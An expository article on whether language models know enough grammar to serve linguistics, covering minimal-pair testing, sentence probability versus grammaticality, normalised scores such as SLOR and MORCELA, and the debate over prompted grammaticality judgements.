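# Testing whether language models know enough grammar to serve as instruments in linguistics

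## What linguists would use a language model for

Linguists who study grammar try to work out the rules that speakers of a language follow but usually can't state. For much of their evidence, they make up sentences, ask native speakers how they sound, and compare these judgements with what a proposed rule predicts. Over the past decade, researchers have tested language models, the programs underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT, on the same sorts of sentences, and some now want to use the results as evidence about human language. Whether they can depends on how well a model handles grammar and on what the linguist hopes to prove.

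### Judgements as data

Yes-no questions in English show how the method works. A learner could turn "The boy can dance" into "Can the boy dance?" by either of two rules: move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as *can* or *is*) to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The boy who is singing can dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the boy who singing can dance?", which English speakers reject, while moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Can the boy who is singing dance?", which they accept. These two judgements are enough to reject the first-auxiliary rule.

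Linguists distinguish acceptability from grammaticality. Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to a speaker, which depends on grammar but also on meaning, memory and frequency. Grammaticality is whether a sentence conforms to the rules of a language, as a theory of that language defines them. *Acceptability and grammaticality* (2013), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, recommends using "acceptable" for the data and "grammatical" for the analysis, because people have reliable intuitions that a sentence is bad but none about why. A later post there, *The deep difference between acceptable and grammatical* (2016), would ban the phrase "grammaticality judgment". People also rate sentences closer to the middle of the scale when the sentences appear inside a longer text, an effect that *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) connects with cognitive load.

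Some sentences sound terrible even though no rule excludes them. English lets a speaker attach a clause to a noun, so "The mouse died" can become "The mouse that the cat bit died". Attaching a clause to *the cat* in the same way gives "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". Linguists call this multiple centre embedding, and most people give up on the sentence. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains why linguists still count it as grammatical. The difficulty grows with each layer, can ease when the innermost noun is a pronoun (*I* instead of *the dog*), and shows up in reaction times and errors, all of which is consistent with listeners running out of working memory. "John ate apple the", by contrast, is easy to process but ungrammatical.

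The reverse happens too. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks the rule that a verb agrees with its subject, here *key*. But speakers produce such sentences and listeners often accept them, presumably because the plural *cabinets* comes right before the verb. Linguists call this error agreement attraction.

Noam Chomsky, the founder of generative linguistics (the school that describes a language by explicit rules for building its sentences), separated competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a given occasion. Inference's *On Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* quotes his passage saying that linguistic theory concerns an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits, distraction and slips. Grammaticality is a matter of competence, so linguists have to infer it from acceptability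 judgements, which are performance.

### What a language model outputs

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, call this prediction task the bedrock of such models. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a probability for a whole sentence. The output does not classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a probable sentence may be ungrammatical.

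To get something like a judgement from probabilities, researchers mostly use minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Everything before the verb is identical, so the plausibility of the scene doesn't affect the comparison, and the researcher checks whether the model gives *are* a higher probability than *is*. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report such results for GPT-2, a small, early model from OpenAI. The correct verb always had the higher probability with plural subjects, and did in 79% of cases with singular subjects. Futrell and Mahowald put human accuracy on the task at 85%. Whether those figures are good enough depends on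 what the model is for.

### Three uses

The most obvious use is as a stand-in for native speakers. Collecting human judgements takes time and money, while a model can judge thousands of sentences quickly. The model's judgements must match those of speakers on the construction under study, since a good average over English grammar could hide a failure there. How the model reaches its judgements hardly matters for this use. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes one way to make the requirement precise, the Alternative Annotator Test. The researcher sets one human annotator aside, and the model passes if it matches the remaining annotators no worse than that person did.

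Linguists have little need of a model where people's judgements already exist, and where none exist, they have to assume from similar cases that the model's judgements would match people's. As a compromise, Chemla, Spector and colleagues (2026) propose in *Co-Linguistics* that linguists record how reliably a model predicts each kind of judgement, use its predictions to develop theories before collecting human data, and leave the final choice between rival theories to human judgements. They expect models to be least reliable on the examples that decide between theories, because people rarely say or write such sentences.

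Linguists could also use a language model to test a learnability claim, which is a claim about what a learner with given biases can or cannot acquire from given input. The best-known such claim concerns the question rule above. Children seem never to consider the first-auxiliary rule, although what they hear supposedly does little to exclude it, so generative linguists infer that children have an innate bias toward rules that refer to structure. This argument from the poverty of the stimulus would lose its force if a learner without that bias acquired the right rule from the same input.

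For this purpose, a close match with human ratings is not enough, because the model's training input and biases also have to be relevant to the claim. The input usually isn't relevant. Ziv and colleagues assume that a child hears about 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would take 730 years to hear as much text as GPT-2 was trained on, some 8 billion tokens, and more than 800,000 years for LLaMA-3.2-3b, a later model from Meta. Researchers who care about this question deliberately train small models, for example on 100 million tokens, which is about nine years of listening.

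The biases are harder to identify. A neural network can have them even though nobody wrote any grammar into it. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) cites an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on a small dataset that fitted a hierarchical rule and a linear rule equally well. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, apparently learned the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks learned the linear one. So when a transformer learns a structural rule, its design has helped, and a linguist who wants to claim that no bias was needed must first find out how.

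In return, the linguist can control the input, which nobody can do with children. Futrell and Mahowald describe a study in which Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text whose subjects and verbs were always adjacent. The text contained nothing like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", so a rule of agreement with the nearest noun would have fitted all of it. The models still favoured *is* in such sentences. A success like this is stronger evidence than a failure would be, because one learner that manages without a supposedly necessary ingredient is a counterexample, whereas a failure may only show that this design, trained in this way, was unsuitable.

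Finally, a linguist can use a model as a simulated learner to generate hypotheses to test on people. The linguist varies what the model reads, observes how it extends a pattern to new words or constructions, and then runs the corresponding experiment on children or adults. The experiment tests the hypothesis, so the model doesn't have to prove it. But the model does have to resemble people in the domain under study, or the linguist will waste expensive experiments on quirks of the software. A model could be a useful guide to how learners extend verbs to new patterns even if it gets quantifiers badly wrong.

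### Theories, proxies or model systems

Linguists and philosophers disagree about what kind of scientific object a language model is, and the answer affects how much any of these uses can deliver. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, takes the boldest position: the models are themselves theories of language. He imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity falls off with distance or with distance squared. The physicist writes both possibilities into one formula,

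F = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²),

and fits α to measurements. A value near 1 favours the first law and a value near 0 the second, so fitting the parameter amounts to choosing a theory. Training a network, on this account, is the same search through a far larger space, except that the winning theory comes out in a form nobody can easily read. And since nobody built in the innate principles that generative linguists had called necessary, Piantadosi concludes that the models' success refutes them. He grants that current models read at least a few thousand times more text than a child hears, but cites work in which 10 to 100 million words sufficed for most of the syntax.

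Kodner and colleagues reply that a theory must offer an explanation people can interpret, and that accurate prediction does not supply one. They compare learning about the mind from language models to learning how birds fly from aeroplanes. Their stronger argument is that testing whether a model can do what human speakers do requires first describing what speakers can do, which takes a linguistic theory. Minimal pairs support this argument, since the decision about which sentence is the good one never comes from the model under test.

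Ziv and colleagues also reject the models as theories, partly because people do better on centre-embedded sentences with more time or memory. There is no reason to think a model would, so nothing in it corresponds to the gap between competence and performance. They accept the models at most as proxies for some other theory, one with weaker grammatical biases than generative linguists assume and without the models' own defects. If a model learns a pattern, a learner of the kind that theory describes might learn it too. But nobody has written the theory down, and the models did not support it in Ziv and colleagues' own tests.

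Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models can serve linguists as model systems, roughly as mice serve biologists, but do not replace linguistic theory. They cite vision as a precedent. Engineers built the network AlexNet to classify images, and networks of its family turned out to develop edge detectors in their early layers and, in higher layers, responses like those in later stages of the primate visual system. Futrell and Mahowald favour the explanation that a hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so brains and machines that solve it tend to converge.

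The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed commentaries alongside the article, and two of them criticize that step. Philip Resnik asks the reader to imagine aliens who absorb nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He sees no reason to expect human mechanisms there. Sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks sense electric fields while dolphins use echolocation. Resnik accepts language models as tools but objects to calling them models of the mind. Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips cite reading research. Probabilities from language models predict a good deal about which words people find hard to process, but they capture poorly what happens when a sentence swaps who did what to whom, or when a linguistic illusion makes a bad sentence sound fine. Psycholinguists want to know the mental steps,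 which a good overall fit to behaviour does not reveal.

Futrell and Mahowald replied in April 2026 in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* They accept the alien comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if sharks with easily examined brains landed among dolphin scientists, the dolphins would learn a lot about catching prey, even though the sharks' mechanisms differ from their own. They concede that the possibility of convergence does not show that it has happened, and that researchers must say which level of explanation they are aiming at. This is a good argument for studying the models, but it does not justify inferring a human mechanism directly from a model's behaviour. The objection does not undermine using models as stand-ins, which never relied on shared mechanisms, or as simulated learners, provided that their suggestions are treated as hypotheses until people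 have taken the test.

Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, argues that the models represent a public language, shared by a community, rather than anything in a speaker's mind. Linguists would still have to build a theory of that language. On this view, it is no objection that a model's input differs greatly from a child's, but the models are less useful to linguists who study competence.

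Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, ask what a model can show about possibility. They borrow an example from Thomas Schelling, who put two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. Segregated districts formed even when a counter needed only about a third of its neighbours to match. This did not show how any real city became segregated, but it undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice. Similarly, a language model that acquires a rule without some supposedly indispensable constraint undermines the claim that the constraint is indispensable. Suzuki and Sugawara think current models fall short of explaining how children actually acquire the rule. Of all these positions, theirs fits the learnability use best, because it doesn't require models to resemble the human mind.

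Whether a model knows enough grammar therefore depends on what it is used for. Ladyman and Nefdt treat it as common ground in the philosophy of science that different models suit different purposes. A language model trained on 800,000 years' worth of text may be an excellent stand-in for speakers but useless for an argument about how children learn language. Each use calls for much the same checks, though their importance varies. They cover how to get a judgment from the model, whether the test sentences and their labels are sound, how closely the model's judgments agree with people's, whether those judgments track sentence structure or some simpler cue, whether the model would also confirm false hypotheses, and whether it reproduces established results from experiments on people.

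## Sentence probability as a measure of grammaticality

A linguist can ask a speaker to judge a sentence, but a language model only predicts text. To get a judgement from a model, the linguist needs a readout, a procedure that turns the model's output or internal state into a judgement. The most common readout uses string probability, the probability a model gives to a whole sentence.

### Scoring a sentence and a pair

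Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens soon gives tiny numbers, so researchers add up their logarithms instead. For a sentence s made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ,

log P(s) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given".

Suppose a model gives *The* a probability of 0.05 at the start of a sentence, *moon* 0.0002 after *The*, and *emerges* 0.001 after *The moon*. The probability of "The moon emerges" is the product of these, 10⁻⁸, and its log probability is the sum of their natural logarithms, −3.0 − 8.5 − 6.9 = −18.4. A log probability closer to zero means a more probable sentence, and surprisal is the same quantity with the minus sign removed. If the model gives *emerge* a probability of only 0.00001 after *The moon*, the log probability of "The moon emerge" is −23.0.

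*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) sets out the standard procedure for scoring a model on such pairs. A pair counts as correct if log P(good) is greater than log P(bad), and accuracy is the share of correct pairs, so guessing would give 50%. The margin, log P(good) − log P(bad), measures how strongly the model favours the good sentence, and for this pair it is 4.6. Tokens before the two sentences diverge add the same amount to both log probabilities and cancel, but later tokens may not, because a wrong verb can change the probability of everything that follows. Comparing whole sentences can therefore give a different result from comparing only *is* and *are*, as in the GPT-2 test with the keys and the cabinet.

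Some models also lack a marker for the beginning of a text, so they have nothing from which to predict the first token. *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues, 2024) handles this in Pythia, a family of openly available models, by leaving the first token out of the sum.

### Probable is not the same as grammatical

Chomsky argued in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) that probability is the wrong measure of grammaticality. He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He assumed that neither string, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote from English. But the original is nonsensical yet grammatical, while the reversed string is ungrammatical. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep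 furiously*, add that speakers say the original with normal intonation and remember it after hearing it once or twice, but recite the reversed string like a list and have trouble recalling it.

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that Chomsky's argument depends on an unstated assumption that a model gives zero probability to anything it has not seen, as a model that simply counted past occurrences would. Statistical models normally set aside some probability for unseen sequences, and a method for doing so was published in 1953. Pereira trained a very simple model on newspaper text to predict each word from the previous one through 16 hidden word classes. The model gave the grammatical string about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

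So even a crude model can tell these two strings apart. But Chomsky also predicted that in a ranking of all strings of a given length by how closely they approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be "scattered throughout the list", and Pereira's result does not test that prediction. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, explain why we should expect such scattering. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but *yak* is a much rarer word, so the second sentence is much less probable. Length also lowers probability. Joining two acceptable sentences with *and* often gives another acceptable sentence, but its probability is not much above the product of their probabilities.

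Lau and colleagues also show that no fixed probability cut-off can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Suppose a sentence counts as grammatical if its probability is above 0.01. The probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can qualify. A lower cut-off would include more sentences, but still a finite number, whereas a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences.

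### The demand for a threshold

In 2024 the issue led to a dispute in the journal *PNAS*. Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada had asked three models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical and had concluded that the models could not tell, partly because they tended to answer yes. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, instead wrote a counterpart for each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and compared the probabilities of the two. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every construction except centre embedding, on which people also did worse than chance. The comparison also predicted human responses, with more people accepting a sentence when its surprisal was lower relative to its counterpart's. The correlations were −0.74 and −0.67 for two versions of GPT-3.

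Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that people had judged the sentences one at a time, while the models only had to choose correctly between two. They argued that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, and that people can tell which without a second sentence for comparison. If surprisal reflected grammaticality, a threshold should therefore separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The paper used the correct answers to find the threshold that classified the most sentences in the same data correctly, but it got only 60% right for one model and 58% for the other. Asking the models directly had given 59% and 56%.

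Lau and colleagues proved that no threshold on raw probability can separate a whole language's grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, however good the model, so a threshold's failure on these sentences is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the grammar. But the proof doesn't explain why minimal pairs should work any better, or why a higher probability for one member of a pair should count as knowledge of grammar. Researchers widely used minimal pairs mostly on the intuition that pairing controls for everything except grammaticality.

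### Messages and errors

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turned the intuition into an argument. They begin with how text comes about. A writer has a message in mind and either puts it into words according to the rules of the language or makes a mistake. The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m),

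where the sum runs over every possible message m and over both values of g, which is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if an error occurs. P(m) is the probability that anyone wants to express the message, P(g | m) is the probability of getting it right or wrong, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that exactly this string results.

To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues define a message as a meaning together with a choice of wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages. Each message has exactly one error-free string, and each grammatical string is the error-free string for exactly one message. An ungrammatical string is not the error-free string for any message, so it can only arise by mistake.

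They also need a model of mistakes. An error occurs with a small probability ε, which is roughly the same for all messages. There are K different errors a writer could make at any point, and each further error is as improbable as the one before. If a string is D errors away from the correct version of m, then

P(s | m, g = 0) ≈ ((1 − ε)/K) · (ε/K)^(D−1).

Now take a grammatical string whose message is m. Its probability is (1 − ε) · P(m), plus small contributions from people who meant something else and slipped. Hu and colleagues assume that these contributions are negligible. Since ε is small,

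P(good) ≈ P(m).

For an ungrammatical string, every term in the sum has g = 0. Multiplying the formula for mistakes by the error rate ε and by P(m) gives (1 − ε) · (ε/K)^D · P(m) for each message. Messages two or more errors away contribute very little. If nearly all of what remains comes from a single message m, one error away, then

P(bad) ≈ (ε/K) · P(m).

Their definition of a minimal pair ensures that the bad sentence has the same message m as the good one. The good sentence must express m correctly. The bad sentence must be one error away from it, and anyone who saw the bad sentence and knew that it contained an error should be almost certain that the writer meant m, so that P(m | bad, g = 0) > 1 − δ for some small δ. Dividing one probability by the other then cancels the probability of the message and leaves K/ε.

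For example, suppose the probability of an error, ε, is 0.01 and the number of possible errors, K, is 100, so that ε/K is 0.0001. Suppose also that one pair has a fairly common message, with probability 10⁻⁸, and another has a very unusual message, with probability 10⁻¹⁴.

| Sentence | Probability of the message | Probability of the string |
|---|---|---|
| Good, common message | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Bad, common message | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |
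| Good, unusual message | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Bad, unusual message | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

In both pairs, the grammatical sentence is about 10,000 times more probable than the ungrammatical one. But the ungrammatical sentence with the common message is about 100 times more probable than the grammatical sentence with the unusual message. Comparing the sentences within each pair therefore gives 100% accuracy, while the best possible probability threshold classifies three of the four sentences correctly.

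To measure separation without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, which is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. Here the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The writer of these four imaginary sentences follows the rules 99% of the time, and the poor separation comes entirely from the difference between the messages.

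*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real-language example. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake but expresses an ordinary message. A grammatical sentence explaining that the key was so rusted that nobody could fit it into the keyhole expresses a complicated and unusual message. People are almost certainly more likely to produce the ungrammatical sentence.

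### Tests on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 existing sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B for English, and a version of GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for Chinese. All were base models, trained only to predict text.

The first prediction is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. If probability reflected grammaticality alone, all the ungrammatical sentences would have the same near-zero probability. Hu and colleagues found a strong positive correlation in both languages. It weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, which they estimated by using another network to convert each sentence into a list of numbers and measuring the distance between the lists.

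This result fits the framework but gives little reason to prefer it to the alternatives. The two sentences in a pair usually have the same length and nearly all the same words, so a model based only on word frequencies would also give them similar probabilities.

White and Arase's experiment is a better test, because they deliberately changed the probability of the messages. They started from BLiMP, a widely used English collection of minimal pairs grouped into 67 paradigms, each built on one pattern to test one grammatical contrast. They regenerated every paradigm with common, rare and very rare words, so that a pair might contrast "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" with "This taxonomy alters this dealerships". Sentence probabilities fell steadily in every model as the words became rarer, but accuracy on the pairs hardly changed. The seven base models scored about 76% to 79% with common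 words, and between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words.

The small losses were uneven. The median change in accuracy was +0.4 points for word forms such as agreement endings, −2.7 for syntax and −2.8 for semantics. The models did worst where the contrast depends on knowing a particular word. For example, to recognize that "All fitters are toiled by most laymen" is ungrammatical, a model must know that *toil* takes no object. A model that has rarely seen the verb in training may not have learned this, even if it has fully learned how passives work.

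Hu and colleagues' second prediction is that the difference between people's acceptability ratings for the two sentences in a pair should correlate with the difference between the sentences' log probabilities. They assume that a rating reflects both how plausible the message is and how many errors separate the sentence from a correct version. Because the two sentences share a message, its plausibility cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other, as it does for log probabilities.

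To test this, Hu and colleagues took English pairs from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had already rated each sentence individually on a seven-point scale. Some of the pairs are barely related. One matches a sentence about apples falling "a short fall" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". They therefore dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most in spelling.

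The differences correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, as the framework predicts, but in Chinese they found no clear sign of this. They suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how closely they matched, that the network measuring similarity of meaning may be worse for Chinese, or that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors. The test was also small, with 213 pairs split by similarity into ten groups of about 20, which is few for a reliable correlation.

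The derivation also has a gap. Taken literally, the error model gives every one-error pair the same margin, log K − log ε, and a constant can't correlate with anything. The prediction works only if some pairs contain more errors than others or some errors are more likely than others. The formula leaves out differences in how likely errors are, though these may well be what people and models both respond to.

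The third prediction, from Chomsky, is that probability should do a poor job of separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when they are pooled rather than compared in pairs. Hu and colleagues pooled five English datasets and tested raw log probability and four adjusted versions of it. No AUC exceeded 0.75. On the English minimal pairs, the same models chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time.

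Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in other languages, using log probability averaged over the tokens. On Dutch pairs, four models reached 75% to 86% accuracy, but their AUC on the same sentences was 0.58 to 0.63. On a Russian collection of single sentences, the AUC was 0.44 to 0.47, so a random ungrammatical sentence tended to score higher than a random grammatical one. The framework allows for this, because AUC can fall below 0.5 when the ungrammatical sentences express likelier messages than the grammatical ones. Wang and colleagues separated the sentences better with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal states.

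These results partly answer Leivada and colleagues' objection. Even a model that has learned the grammar can be expected to separate the sentences poorly, so we can't tell from the 60% figure whether GPT-3 had learned it. But people can judge sentences one at a time, and in a separate article that Hu and colleagues quote, Leivada and colleagues call a model's need for a comparison "an inherent discrepancy from humans". Hu and colleagues reply that a fair test has to suit the subject, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. This is a reasonable defence of using pairs to find out what a model has learned, but it doesn't justify treating string probability as equivalent to a speaker's judgement of a single sentence.

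### What the assumptions leave out

Hu and colleagues illustrate their definitions with the eight strings that combine *the* or *a*, *moon* or *moons*, and *emerge* or *emerges*. Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". They count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings. GPT-2 assigned the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely talk about several moons.

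Two strings that differ by one word may not form a minimal pair in the strict sense, which requires near certainty about the message the writer meant. "The moon emerge" is one letter away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges". A reader can't be almost certain that the writer meant several moons and also almost certain that the writer meant one, so the string can't form a minimal pair with both sentences. The agreement tests that linguists like best have the same weakness. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" might come from someone who chose the wrong verb or from someone who meant one key and added an *s*. If the message about one key is much more common, it raises the probability of the ungrammatical sentence, and the model may seem to fail at agreement when it has only learned what people talk about.

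Hu and colleagues also assume that a good sentence is not too close to the correct wording of a much likelier message. Using the numbers in the table above, suppose the good sentence with the unusual message were one error away from the sentence with the common message. Slips by people who meant the common message would contribute 10⁻¹² to the good sentence's probability, and people who meant the unusual message would contribute only 10⁻¹⁴, so about 99% of its probability would come from mistakes. A model could give such a sentence a reasonable probability without having learned that it is grammatical. This matters most for the rare constructions that linguists use to decide between theories.

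The single error rate is another simplification, because some mistakes, such as agreement attraction, are far more common than others. Hu and colleagues concede that people may make more errors than usual when a message needs several layers of centre embedding. Comparing the two sentences in a pair still gives the right verdict as long as people make the mistake less often than they get the sentence right. The size of the margin is harder to interpret, since it depends on how often people make the mistake as well as how badly the sentence breaks a rule.

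Most importantly, the equation describes text, so it applies to a model only to the extent that the model has learned the distribution of text accurately. Hu and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for moderately large models trained on internet-scale data. It is less safe for the small models that researchers train to test learnability claims. A correct choice on a pair also doesn't show whether the model learned a rule about subjects or merely which words tend to occur near one another.

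Language models almost never write ungrammatical sentences, yet the probabilities they give to good and bad sentences overlap a lot, which Hu and colleagues find counterintuitive. The framework explains most of this. If errors occur 1% of the time, 99% of what a model writes is grammatical. In a test set, about half the sentences are ungrammatical, and a sentence that nobody would write counts as much as one that people write every day.

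### Correcting for length and word frequency

Sometimes a linguist needs scores for single sentences, for example to predict how people will rate them on a scale. Raw probability won't do, because long sentences and rare words lower it far more than they lower human ratings. The usual solution is to adjust the score. The simplest adjustment divides by the number of words or tokens in the sentence, written |s|:

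mean log probability = log P(s) / |s|.

An average does not keep falling as the sentence gets longer, so an unlimited number of sentences can lie above a threshold, and Lau and colleagues' proof no longer applies. To correct for rare words as well, researchers compute a unigram probability, P_u(s), by multiplying together how often each word occurs in a large body of text, without regard to context. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, is

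SLOR = (log P(s) − log P_u(s)) / |s|.

Adam Pauls and Dan Klein introduced the formula in 2012 for another purpose. Hu and colleagues showed that it equals how much more likely each word in the sentence is in its context than on its own, averaged over the words. A sentence therefore scores well when its words fit together, whether or not they are common.

Lau and colleagues tested such scores on sentences that they had machine-translated into another language and back, which introduced errors of varying severity. People recruited online rated the resulting sentences. On 2,500 sentences from the British National Corpus, the raw log probability from a recurrent neural network (a predecessor of the transformer) correlated at 0.32 with the average human rating. Mean log probability reached 0.39 and SLOR 0.53. For comparison, one person's ratings correlated at roughly 0.7 with the average of everyone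 else's. On German sentences from Wikipedia, SLOR raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.69, not far below the human figure of about 0.77.

Other scores look only at the least expected words, on the theory that a grammatical error should cause a sudden dip in probability at one place. On English Wikipedia, a score based only on the third least expected word in each sentence reached 0.62, against 0.57 for SLOR.

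No correction is best for every model. For early transformers, *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports that a formula called PenLP, which adjusts for sentence length, worked better than SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues worked out why SLOR does badly on transformers. Their score, MORCELA, is

(log P(s) − β · log P_u(s) + γ) / |s|.

If β is 1 and γ is 0, this formula is exactly SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues instead estimated both values separately for each model by fitting the formula to human ratings. They used 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and measured the correlation only on sentences held out of the fitting.

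The fitted score did better than SLOR for every model. The largest gain in correlation was 0.17, for the two biggest Pythia models. This gain closed 46% of the gap between SLOR and a ceiling of 0.86, which is the correlation between the average ratings of two random halves of the participants. For the same two models, the fitted score's gain over raw log probability was 0.33.

β was below 1 in every model, and generally smaller in larger models, so SLOR corrects too much for rare words. Suppose, for illustration, that *yak* is 1,000 times rarer than *cat* overall but only 100 times less probable after "I saw a". SLOR corrects for the full factor of 1,000, so it scores "I saw a yak" higher than "I saw a cat", though people find both acceptable. A β of two-thirds would make the scores equal.

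Larger models need less correction because they are better at predicting rare words from context. The name of a chemical compound is rare in general but quite likely in a chemistry article, and a good model assigns it a higher probability there. Tjuatja and colleagues confirmed this on about 100 million tokens of text. Models whose predictions depended less on a word's overall frequency generally matched human ratings better and needed a smaller β.

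Dividing by length also overcorrects, favouring long sentences. The fitted γ was positive in every model, which offsets this by raising the scores of short sentences. Most of the improvement came from γ. Fitting β alone barely helped, although fitting both was worthwhile for all but one very small model.

Reading times show the opposite trend. Tjuatja and colleagues cite work by Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler in which larger models predicted human reading times worse than smaller ones did. They suspect that rare words slow readers down even when the context makes them predictable. If so, a model can predict those words too well to match reading times and still match acceptability ratings well.

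Fitting β and γ requires human ratings. Tjuatja and colleagues fitted the values to American speakers' judgements of English, and they warn that these may change with larger and more varied data. A linguist who wants a stand-in for speakers of a language without such ratings has to borrow the values from elsewhere. Minimal pairs require no fitting if the linguist writes both sentences with the same length and almost the same words.

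## Asking the model for a judgement and reading its internal states

Linguists can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, as they would ask a speaker. The answer, called a prompted judgement, covers a single sentence, which string probability handles badly, and linguists can get it even when a company keeps its model's probabilities private. But to answer correctly, a model must both distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and report the distinction.

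Another option is to ignore the model's output and read its internal states with a probe. This assumes that whatever the probe finds was already in the model, not learned by the probe during its own training.

### The dispute over the yes-bias

The *PNAS* dispute began with prompted judgements. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested eight constructions, including agreement attraction, centre embedding and the order of adverbs, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Between November 2022 and February 2023, they asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for every sentence. The models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human examples or feedback, and the original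 ChatGPT.

The models answered correctly 57% of the time. Half the sentences were grammatical, but the models said yes 75% of the time. Text-davinci-003 said yes 89% of the time and was correct 56% of the time, which implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 83% of the ungrammatical ones.

The models also gave inconsistent answers when asked about the same sentence repeatedly. On average, 1.84 of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the model's more common answer; an even split would be five. Counting only the more common answer for each sentence increased the bias toward yes, to 85% of sentences. Eighty native speakers also judged the same sentences ten times each. They did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones, and their answers became more consistent with repetition.

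Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the rules, since a person who has learned a rule applies it consistently. They expected critics to reply that the models had misunderstood the question. They argued that if this reply is accepted, critics can dismiss any test that suits humans as unsuitable for models, and nobody could refute the claim that models have human-like abilities.

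In 2024 Hu and colleagues objected that the question tests whether a model has learned what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it has learned the grammar. They compared probabilities within pairs and also repeated the prompting. The original prompt had left the models' answers open, whereas the human participants had been told to press one of two keys. When the new prompt gave the models the same two options, the yes-bias disappeared for text-davinci-003 but not for text-davinci-002. Both stayed near chance, so the bias can't have been the only reason for their poor results. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, did better than the people.

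Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. It marks sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted them. Some participants also accepted *themselves* as a singular pronoun, as many English speakers do. Some apparent human errors may therefore be real variation between speakers.

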